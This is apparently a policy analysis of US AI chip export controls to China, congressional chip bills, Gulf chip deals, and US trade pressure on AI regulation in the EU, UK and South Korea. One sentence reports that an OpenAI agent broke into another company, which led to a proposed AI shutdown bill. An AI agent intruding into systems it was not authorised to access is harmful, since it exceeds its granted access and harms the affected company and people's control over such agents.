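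The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced no comparable list of purchases. The Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video six days earlier, and Trump said he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers. On 25 November the administration proposed a new 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, on top of existing 25 per cent tariffs on some technology and industrial products, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026). China had already said it would adjust its own tariffs if Washington replaced those the court had struck down.

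### November 2026 as a test

BIS issued the remote access rule on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, which suggests that Washington doesn't treat chip controls simply as something to trade away. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the rule as a response to public anger over Nvidia, meant to be strict enough to answer critics at home without antagonising China too much.

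Trump's remarks that day suggest the opposite. Asked about a split among his advisers over China, he said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there," according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goons’ Secret Clashes Before Big Overseas Trip Exposed*. He seemed to be defending the Commerce Department's delay in acting against Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November, four days after the summit. The remote access rule was also held up for months, by Trump's courtship of Xi and by advisers who opposed a commercial fight with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

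Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports that on 17 November China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and departing from the two leaders' agreements, and threatened countermeasures if it persisted. But on 24 November, with the rule in force, Beijing extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January, the end date given in Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026). China evidently valued the truce more than immediate retaliation, though it may also be saving its response for the January talks.

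Trump then suggested that a chip's age could determine whether it can be sold to China. In an interview from Shenzhen, he said he would allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in "two years or three years", once something better had replaced them, and dismissed the H200 as semi-obsolete, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. His term ends in January 2029, so his successor will be in office for most of that period.

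One reading of these events is that the US will negotiate over any chip if the offer is good enough. In August 2025 Trump talked about allowing a weakened Blackwell, and he wanted to use his meeting with Xi in Busan to discuss Huang's request to sell Blackwells to China. He dropped the idea after Rubio, Greer and Lutnick all opposed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia’s Push to Export AI Chips to China*. This suggests that his advisers, more than any principle of his own, set the limit on new chips.

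On the other reading, only older chips are for sale. Trump has not approved any version of the Blackwell for China, through a trade war and four meetings with Xi. The Free Press Journal's *'We Want To Protect Our Geniuses': Trump Backs Jensen Huang* reports that after the Shenzhen summit he repeated that he wanted to keep Blackwells out of China but would accept sales of older chips. Such a policy keeps China's purchases a generation behind, but it lets China buy more powerful chips as Nvidia releases new products and its current ones become older chips.

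The second reading fits the record on chip sales better, but it fits enforcement much less well. Trump refused to sell the newest chips, but his administration suspended the Affiliates Rule and took months to act on remote access and Megaspeed. Those delays gave Chinese companies time to use chips they could not legally import. Postponing a rule also attracts less attention than licensing a new chip, so it is an easier concession for a president who wants a good summit.

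The Affiliates Rule will return after 10 January 2027 unless the two governments extend the truce again. China's Commerce Ministry said in September that it was confident of a further extension. If Washington let the rule return and still renewed the rest of the truce, that would be good evidence that it had stopped trading enforcement for metals.

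## The contest over chip sales inside Washington

A president can suspend an export rule before a summit, but he can't suspend a statute unless Congress has authorized him to. Members of Congress who oppose chip sales to China have therefore tried to write limits on those sales into law. They failed in 2025 but were close to succeeding in early December 2026, after a scandal over alleged Chinese spying on the head of Nvidia.

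### Who wants what

Nvidia and AMD want to keep selling to China. Supporters of sales argue that bans help Huawei and that legal revenue pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. They also say that smuggling cases prove only that the controls can be evaded, The Business Times reports. AMD attracts less attention than Nvidia, but Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists approvals for it to send about 225,000 chips to companies belonging to ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company DiDi.

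Some of Nvidia's customers disagree with it about selling chips to China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it gains if they are short of chips. American cloud companies also compete with Chinese buyers for Nvidia's limited supply. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon were supporting a bill to put American buyers first.

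The Commerce Department has to both promote American exports and enforce the limits on them. The Business Times reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the main critic inside the government of how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick enforces those limits. The White House has sided with Lutnick in public. Neither man has a simple position. Bessent once called the H20 a negotiating chip, and Lutnick opposed selling Blackwells. The departments seem to disagree mostly about older chips and about how hard to pursue companies that break the rules.

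The critics in Congress come from both parties. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told The Ripon Society (2026), a Republican policy group, that Congress should not tell chip companies where to sell, except when it comes to AI chips, because he thinks American military dominance depends on them. At a January 2026 hearing, lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States, but Mast said China probably would if Nvidia could sell there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

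Democrats make the same military argument and have a partisan reason to look into Trump's dealings with Nvidia. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, has pointed to Nvidia's reported $25 million gift towards the White House ballroom, which he says came months before Trump approved the H200 sales. The timing alone doesn't show that Nvidia got anything in return.

### How Nvidia won in 2025

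Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American companies before selling them to China. The Senate passed it as part of its version of the defence bill. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that the act was "detrimental" to the United States. He also met Trump. The final defence bill left out the act.

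Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop him, Eastland reports. If that figure is right, the campaign cost Nvidia less than it earned from the China region in five hours of its latest quarter.

Trump approved H200 sales soon afterwards. Most Republicans avoided criticising him in public, although some were unhappy in private, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Nvidia's victory was incomplete, because the January 2026 rule on H200 sales requires that exports to China do not delay American orders. Banks says the rule contains the core of his bill.

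Mast responded to the H200 decision with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over chip exports like the one it has over arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reports that his first draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists seven original sponsors, all Republicans.

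The bill's opponents nevertheless portrayed it as an attack on Trump. David Sacks, who advised the president on AI, reposted a claim that former Obama and Biden staff and critics of Trump were behind it. The post singled out Amodei. According to *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*, one person following the bill thought the media campaign had improved the bill's chances. Roll Call (2026) reports that Mast's committee approved it by 42 votes to two on 21 January, despite White House opposition.

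### Megaspeed and the Huang affair

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion that it had smuggled some of them to China, which it denies. In October 2025, Nvidia decided to block sales to Megaspeed. But Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told lawmakers on 2 December 2026 that he may not have told Nvidia's customers in Southeast Asia about the block, so some of them may have kept supplying Megaspeed. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List 13 months after Nvidia's decision.

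According to Lau and colleagues, The New York Times reported that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Teter said Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had allowed him to speak to the investigators. The investigators told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation. Teter's account comes from Mast's committee, which summarised testimony given behind closed doors. Mast sponsors the Overwatch Act.

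On 29 October 2026 the Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this. Jensen Huang admitted an affair with her but says he never believed she was a spy. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its directors. If the intelligence officials are right, someone working for Beijing was close to the executive who had lobbied Trump for the H200 sales.

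### The licensing records

Mast published the government's licensing records on 19 November. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and Commerce had approved about a quarter of them. It approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). These four companies account for 31 per cent of the approved chips, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said their share raised doubts about whether Commerce had seriously reviewed the applications. By Mathur's figures, DiDi was approved for almost 100,000 chips, more than Alibaba.

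The records are weaker evidence that Commerce was careless than they first appear. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after Commerce had cleared their licences. Commerce replied that its January rule sets extra security requirements for every applicant. Few of the approved chips have reached China, so the records mainly show how much Commerce was willing to allow. Kessler told Mast's committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments, and Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

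Teter's testimony raised another doubt about Commerce's approach, because it described Chinese companies commenting on conditions meant to limit their own use of the chips. In early 2026 the department showed Nvidia its draft conditions for H200 sales, and Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments. Teter then presented the Chinese companies' views on a call with US agencies, at Kessler's request, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. A seller has good reason to ask whether its customers can meet the conditions of a sale. It is unclear whether Commerce changed anything in response to the companies' comments.

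Much of the criticism fell on Lutnick. House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family had influenced his decisions.

### What the new bills would do

Congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the 2027 defence bill. As of early December 2026, the negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it, so the details below come from earlier versions and press reports.

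The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. Lau and colleagues describe a November draft that would have made the ban permanent, but Eastland, writing after the leaders' agreement, says it would last at least 18 months. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Senator Banks also gave 18 months when he got a version into the Senate's defence bill in July. Eighteen months is the better-supported figure until the text appears.

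A ban of that length would hardly restrict Trump. If it became law around New Year, it could end in mid-2028. Trump said in November 2026 that he would allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, which means late 2028 at the earliest. The ban would mainly stop him from changing his mind while it lasted.

The Overwatch Act treats weaker chips such as the H200 differently. Under Banks's July version, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce American supply, break the rules on users or help unauthorised people rent the chips. Mast's original House version went further by giving Congress 30 days to block a licence. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* explains that Congress would have to do this by enacting a joint resolution. The president could veto it, so opponents of a sale would normally need two-thirds of both chambers.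 Banks's summary of the July version does not mention a power to block licences.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking of exported chips or monitoring of stocks of them. Nvidia and other companies had said through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But shortly before Huang's public hearing, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Nvidia software that can locate chips for government audits. That makes its earlier objection harder to defend, though the reliability of a tracking system run by the seller depends on the seller reporting accurately to the government.

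The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron. Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China cannot make advanced chips without foreign tools and probably won't be able to for years.

Negotiators softened the rules on maintenance. An earlier text would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. These machines need regular repairs and replacement parts. The newer text allows servicing with US permission. This concession is important because officials can grant permission in return for something else, which a ban would have prevented.

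A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House. It would let Commerce require licences for renting out controlled chips when their use could seriously threaten US security or foreign policy. That would settle whether BIS had the authority for its November rule. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, also backs provisions on remote access in the Overwatch Act.

Trump would find it hard to veto the whole defence bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says the president needs it for higher military spending and the war in Iran. But a signed bill could have a limited effect, because BIS, which both parties say is short of experts, would have to enforce it under a president who favours some of the sales.

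### Why Congress acted in 2026

Both years' bills got as far as the final talks between congressional leaders, but only in 2026 did the leaders keep the chip measures.

Support among ordinary members doesn't explain the difference, because it was already there before the Times report of 29 October. The Senate passed the Gain AI Act in 2025. In 2026, Mast's committee approved the Overwatch Act in January and the Match Act in April, and Banks got the Overwatch Act into the Senate's defence bill in July. Evidence of diversion wasn't new either, since officials had been investigating Megaspeed for two years.

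The change came among congressional leaders. In November Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, spoke of a growing consensus for restrictions, and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called new limits highly probable. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, cited Huang's reinstatement as a reason to act. The scandal made siding with Nvidia embarrassing, and Huang was no longer an effective lobbyist. His televised testimony on 3 December contributed little to the change, because the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval shortly before the hearing began.

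The midterm elections are another possible explanation. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, five days after the Times report, and the two events were too close together for timing to separate their effects. Republican leaders now had a reason to settle the terms before losing control in January. Nvidia also had less to lose, because it had already stopped its licensed H200 sales to China. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips. But the leaders' statements suggest that the scandal was the main cause.

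### Whether catastrophic risk was part of the debate

Lawmakers argued for the bills almost entirely in terms of China. When his House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, Mast told members that AI chips were already shaping wars and decisions about using nuclear weapons. He was worried about what China could do with AI systems, and did not discuss whether people might lose control of them.

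In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), Mast also said that "AI works to improve other AI", so a country that gets ahead keeps pulling further ahead. He treated this as a reason to move faster, while researchers who fear a catastrophe often warn about the same process because AI systems could improve faster than people learn to control them.

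Amodei is the main exception. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. This argument makes catastrophic risk one of the reasons for the controls, but the bills' sponsors did not adopt it. They had little need to, since the military argument already appealed to both parties and required nothing of American AI developers.

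Congress addressed the dangers of AI itself in other bills. One would let the Homeland Security Department order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system. Two House members introduced it in July after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into another company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It was still in committee in late November. The defence bill that the House passed in July includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* says the programme covers only the Defense Department. The Overwatch Act, by contrast, would order the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" for beating China.

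## How American trade policy affects other countries' AI rules

While Congress was drafting new limits on chip sales to China, the Trump administration was trying to sell more American AI to other countries. Access to American chips and the threat of tariffs both give those countries a reason to please Washington, and either could influence the rules they write for AI companies.

### The export programme

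On 23 July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), has the stated aims of getting American technology, standards and "governance models" adopted worldwide and making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, which groups of companies put together so that a foreign buyer can get a whole working system at once. Each package has five layers:

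- **Hardware:** chips, servers, data storage, networks and cloud services.
- **Data:** systems for preparing and labelling data.
- **Models:** the AI models themselves.
- **Security:** protection against theft and cyberattack.
- **Applications:** software for a particular use, such as teaching, medicine or farming.

Companies could apply from April to June 2026 under the conditions in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). American manufacturing should normally account for at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value, though Commerce can accept a package that falls short. That share may be hard to reach because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan. Americans must normally own at least 51 per cent of any company that supplies a closed model. Packages cannot include open-weight models from China.

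Commerce promises the chosen groups introductions to foreign governments, quicker review of export licences and help finding federal loans, but it does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a sale. It received 78 applications, three times as many as expected (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). On 16 November 2026 it named the first 33 groups under the program's new name, the American SI Exports Program. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* counts 19 lead companies among them. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support with a single foreign deal, without offering all five layers (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

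The programme may change little, because the government could approve deals that companies would have made anyway, as Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 groups, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so a sale to one more wouldn't show that the programme had worked. A better test is whether a buyer who was leaning towards a Chinese supplier chose an American one. The Commerce Department said it would favour markets where American help could change the buyer's choice, but it can support a package for any market.

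### The Gulf deals

The largest sales began outside the programme. Until 2025 the United States blocked big chip exports to the Gulf states for fear they would reach China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). Trump reversed this policy. During his visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. G42, an AI company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, is building the first one-gigawatt section with American partners.

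In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each. Earlier on the day of the approval, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*.

The Emirates then got much better terms than Saudi Arabia. Since 10 July 2026, American companies have been able to send advanced chips to G42 and its cloud division, Core42, without a licence, whereas Saudi Arabia has only a licence, which the US can revoke. BIS justified the change in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) by saying that the Emirates had helped the United States against Iran, had invested more than $1 trillion in America and was running a good export control system of its own.

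G42 and Core42 will have to apply again for this status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Export control experts told the business newsletter EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). BIS has not explained whether G42 would need an American owner or only an American registration. An American owner might change who controls the chips, but registration alone would not help prevent their misuse.

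The known deals are at very different stages:

| Country | Approved or announced | Position by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | 35,000 chips in November 2025; licence-free sales to G42 and Core42 since July 2026 | First section of the Abu Dhabi campus under construction |
| Saudi Arabia | 35,000 chips in November 2025 | Humain runs Nvidia and AMD systems for customers and plans about 27,000 more Nvidia chips |
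| Qatar | 300,000 chips on 23 November 2026, up to 200,000 of them for American-owned data centres | Approved |
| Israel | More than 200,000 chips by 2030 | Planned by Nvidia's partners |

The numbers of chips approved and planned are thus much larger than the number known to be running. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* describes Humain's systems as live but does not give the number of chips. Some of the capacity counted as Saudi will also serve Americans. In Humain's newest plan with Nvidia, 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

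### Whether the sales keep China out

Supporters say that countries will buy from China if they can't buy from America. Huawei has expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*. A government that builds its data centres, trains its engineers and writes its software around one company's chips will find it expensive to switch later, so an early sale can matter for years.

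This argument is weak for the largest chip orders, at least for now, because Huawei makes few chips and Chinese customers want most of them. Huawei could probably supply a ministry in Latin America, but not a five-gigawatt data center campus. The argument is stronger for models, because anyone can download the best Chinese ones for free. But selling American chips doesn't stop buyers from using Chinese models, which also run on Nvidia hardware. The Commerce Department can keep those models out of the packages it promotes, but buyers can still install them themselves.

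The main security objection is that China could still obtain the chips or access to them. G42 has cut its ties with Huawei, but large Emirati state funds still invest in China, and Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much* (2026). BIS replies that it keeps an officer in the Emirates to watch for diversion. Large campuses with American partners are also easier to inspect than the small dealers behind much of the smuggling in Southeast Asia, though inspections would do little to detect remote access.

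The data centres could also come under attack. Iran struck two Amazon facilities in the Emirates in March 2026, and Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held only in one of the affected zones. Democrats also object that an Abu Dhabi company bought 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business in a $500 million transaction, and have asked whether this influenced the chip approvals. So far there is evidence of the purchase and the approvals, but not of a link between them.

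None of these objections is about AI systems that cause harm by themselves. Commerce's criteria for choosing packages include cybersecurity but not tests for dangerous abilities, and BIS did not require such tests when it gave G42 access to chips. A supporter could say that American companies will run many of these data centres and that Washington can stop future deliveries. This does give the US government leverage, which it has used to ask G42 to become American and could also use to demand safety testing from buyers.

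### How trade can change regulation

Trump's order also directs the State Department to help partners create "pro-innovation regulatory" environments for American AI and to study foreign rules that make American products less competitive. The order doesn't name any country or law, so its effect depends on what diplomats ask for.

Trade can affect AI rules in three main ways. One is the race to the bottom, in which governments relax their rules to attract companies that could go elsewhere. Each government may end up with weaker rules than it would have chosen if its neighbours had kept theirs. Researchers have looked for such races in company law and pollution control, with mixed results, partly because companies also care about skilled workers, customers and cheap power. It is also hard to prove that a government relaxed a rule for fear of losing companies, since it may have decided that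 the rule was bad.

The Brussels effect works in the opposite direction, spreading EU rules to other countries through trade. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named it. A company that wants European customers has to follow European law, and if making one product is cheaper than making two, it follows the same rules everywhere. Other governments may then copy the law, because their own exporters already comply with it.

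Whether this works for AI depends on the rule. Training a frontier model is so expensive that no developer would train a separate one for Europe. If EU law makes a developer test its model for dangerous abilities, people elsewhere therefore benefit too. But a company can easily add a warning label for European users only. It can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with models that handle images, blaming unpredictable regulation.

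Third, the United States threatens other countries directly. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American companies. In August he threatened new tariffs and restrictions on American chips for countries that kept such taxes and rules. The chip threat weakens the Brussels effect because, although American companies need European customers, European companies also need American chips and can't get enough chips elsewhere.

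Canada agreed to repeal a tax on large technology companies in response to an American trade threat. It had passed a 3 per cent tax on the companies' revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Two days later, the Canadian government announced that it would repeal the tax so that talks could resume. But this was a tax rather than a safety measure, and the evidence that trade threats change AI rules is much less clear.

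### The European Union

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The act's longest list of duties applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants, mark exams, decide on loans or assist the police. Companies must manage the risks, check their data, keep records and let people oversee the systems. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay them in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws. The National Law Review reports that the AI part entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It changed some dates and left others alone:

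| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

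The Omnibus also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

The Commission attributed the delay to two practical problems. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to prove compliance were late, and some member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the duties. Both problems were real, but the Commission could have dealt with them by issuing temporary guidance, so they don't fully explain its choice.

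Europe also had an economic reason. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission on why Europe was falling behind the United States and China. He partly blamed heavy and overlapping technology rules, and a year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay. France and Germany called for a one-year delay the day before the Commission made its proposal. Draghi's report came out before Trump was re-elected, so the worry about competitiveness can't have been only a response to Trump's threats.

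The United States also put pressure on the EU over its AI rules. Vice President JD Vance told European leaders in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That April, the US mission in Brussels wrote to the European Commission to object to its draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In the trade agreement of August 2025, the EU said it planned to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, and both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The agreement does not mention the AI Act.

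The best evidence that Washington had some influence is a Financial Times report from November 2025, in which a senior EU official said Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the act. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, had earlier denied that American pressure was behind the EU's lighter approach. These talks don't prove her wrong, because the Commission might have planned the changes anyway and hoped to get some credit for them.

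The parts of the act that the EU left unchanged suggest that the Omnibus had mainly European causes. They include the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a model off the market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. If American threats had been the main cause of the Omnibus, these would have been the obvious rules to delay. The EU instead delayed rules that European banks, manufacturers and software companies also disliked, and did not give those companies the delay they had requested for general-purpose models.

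The delay leaves job applicants and borrowers with less protection for another 16 months, but it does not affect the part of the act that deals most directly with catastrophic risk from frontier models. Washington could still influence how strictly the Commission enforces that part. A concession on enforcement would be hard for outsiders to see, because a decision not to open a case attracts little attention.

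The same duties are a good test of the Brussels effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the final code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The developers that signed generally publish one safety framework worldwide, as the Brussels effect predicts. But many had promised such frameworks in 2024, before the code existed, and California now requires them too. The EU has probably only made those promises harder to drop.

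### The United Kingdom

Britain made three decisions that seemed to bring it closer to American policy on AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, it joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that about 60 other countries and organisations, including China, supported. Three days later, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It also repeatedly delayed a promised law on frontier models.

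The British government said it did not sign the Paris declaration because the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said he was not aware of the United States' reasons for refusing to sign. Many safety researchers also thought the declaration was weak, so Britain's explanation is plausible. Britain's refusal alongside the United States would have pleased Washington whether or not that explanation was true.

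Ministers said the renamed institute would focus on crime and security threats, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or free speech. This suited the Trump administration, which disliked both the word "safety" and work on bias. But the new name is weak evidence that Britain cares less about catastrophic risk, because the institute has continued to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, including the cyberattack skills of open-weight models in 2026.

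Britain's delay of its promised AI law is a more serious change. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In February 2025 The Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration and feared the bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. If the sources were right, direct diplomacy and a race to the bottom both contributed to the delay. The government said it still intended to legislate and wanted to get the law right. Ministers later talked of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which gave them another reason for delay.

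The government's 7 September 2026 update on AI policy did not list a frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

Britain held back on regulating AI but still came under American trade pressure. The two countries signed a technology agreement during Trump's state visit in September 2025, but Washington suspended it in December. The Financial Times reported that American officials were unhappy with Britain's food standards and its 2 per cent tax on digital companies. Britain kept the tax anyway. Since its government could refuse an American demand, it is harder to blame Washington alone for the absence of an AI law.

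### South Korea

South Korea passed a general AI law even though it depends on the United States for defence and sells it many cars and chips. Its National Assembly approved the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a service uses generative AI, and must take extra care with "high-impact" systems in fields such as health, hiring and lending. Developers of very large models must assess and reduce safety risks. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea.

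The act is often described as an example of the Brussels effect because its high-impact category resembles the EU's high-risk one. But Korean lawmakers had been debating AI bills since 2020, and much of the act is devoted to their other aim, promoting the industry. For very large models, the government chose a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's and the same as California's.

The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year because companies needed time to prepare. Ministers may also have wanted to avoid a dispute with Washington, since American companies had complained about the act, but Korean start-ups had asked for more time as well.

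The trade record gives little evidence that Washington weakened South Korea's AI Basic Act. In a joint statement with the United States in November 2025, South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its rules on online platforms and network fees, but the statement did not mention the act. Four days after the act took effect, Trump threatened to raise the tariff on Korean goods from 15 to 25 per cent. He blamed the National Assembly for failing to approve the trade agreement and did not mention AI. South Korea cannot impose fines under the act until January 2027 at the earliest, and the first test of American influence may be whether it fines an American company.

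## The China argument against AI regulation in the United States

The Trump administration objects to foreign rules on American AI companies, but those companies' main legal duties on frontier safety come from American states. Opponents of these duties argue that if California or Congress burdens American developers, China will catch up. This argument has worked best where a president can act alone, and less well in legislatures, whose members also worry about child safety and about losing their own powers.

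### The veto of SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against mass casualties and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue those that failed to. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

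Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention China or any other foreign rival. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, regardless of how people used them. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He raised competition only indirectly, noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warning against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He also wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

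The bill's opponents said more about competition, but they mostly meant competition between places to do business. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill had put California's position as the global hub of innovation at "tremendous risk". OpenAI had warned that engineers and founders would leave the state, though they could have gone to Texas as easily as to China. A governor chooses which reasons to give publicly, so this lobbying may have mattered more than the veto message suggests.

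### The race argument in the White House

Biden issued his 2023 executive order on AI partly because of warnings about dangerous models. It required developers to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 in a list of 78 Biden orders and memoranda, mostly on other subjects, and gave no separate reason for revoking it. Three days later he gave a competitive reason in Executive Order 14179, which aimed to "retain global leadership in artificial intelligence" but didn't name China.

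OpenAI made the argument more directly in March 2025, when it advised the White House that China could benefit if American companies had to comply with "overly burdensome state laws". The company wanted a federal arrangement based on voluntary cooperation, so the argument also served its own interests.

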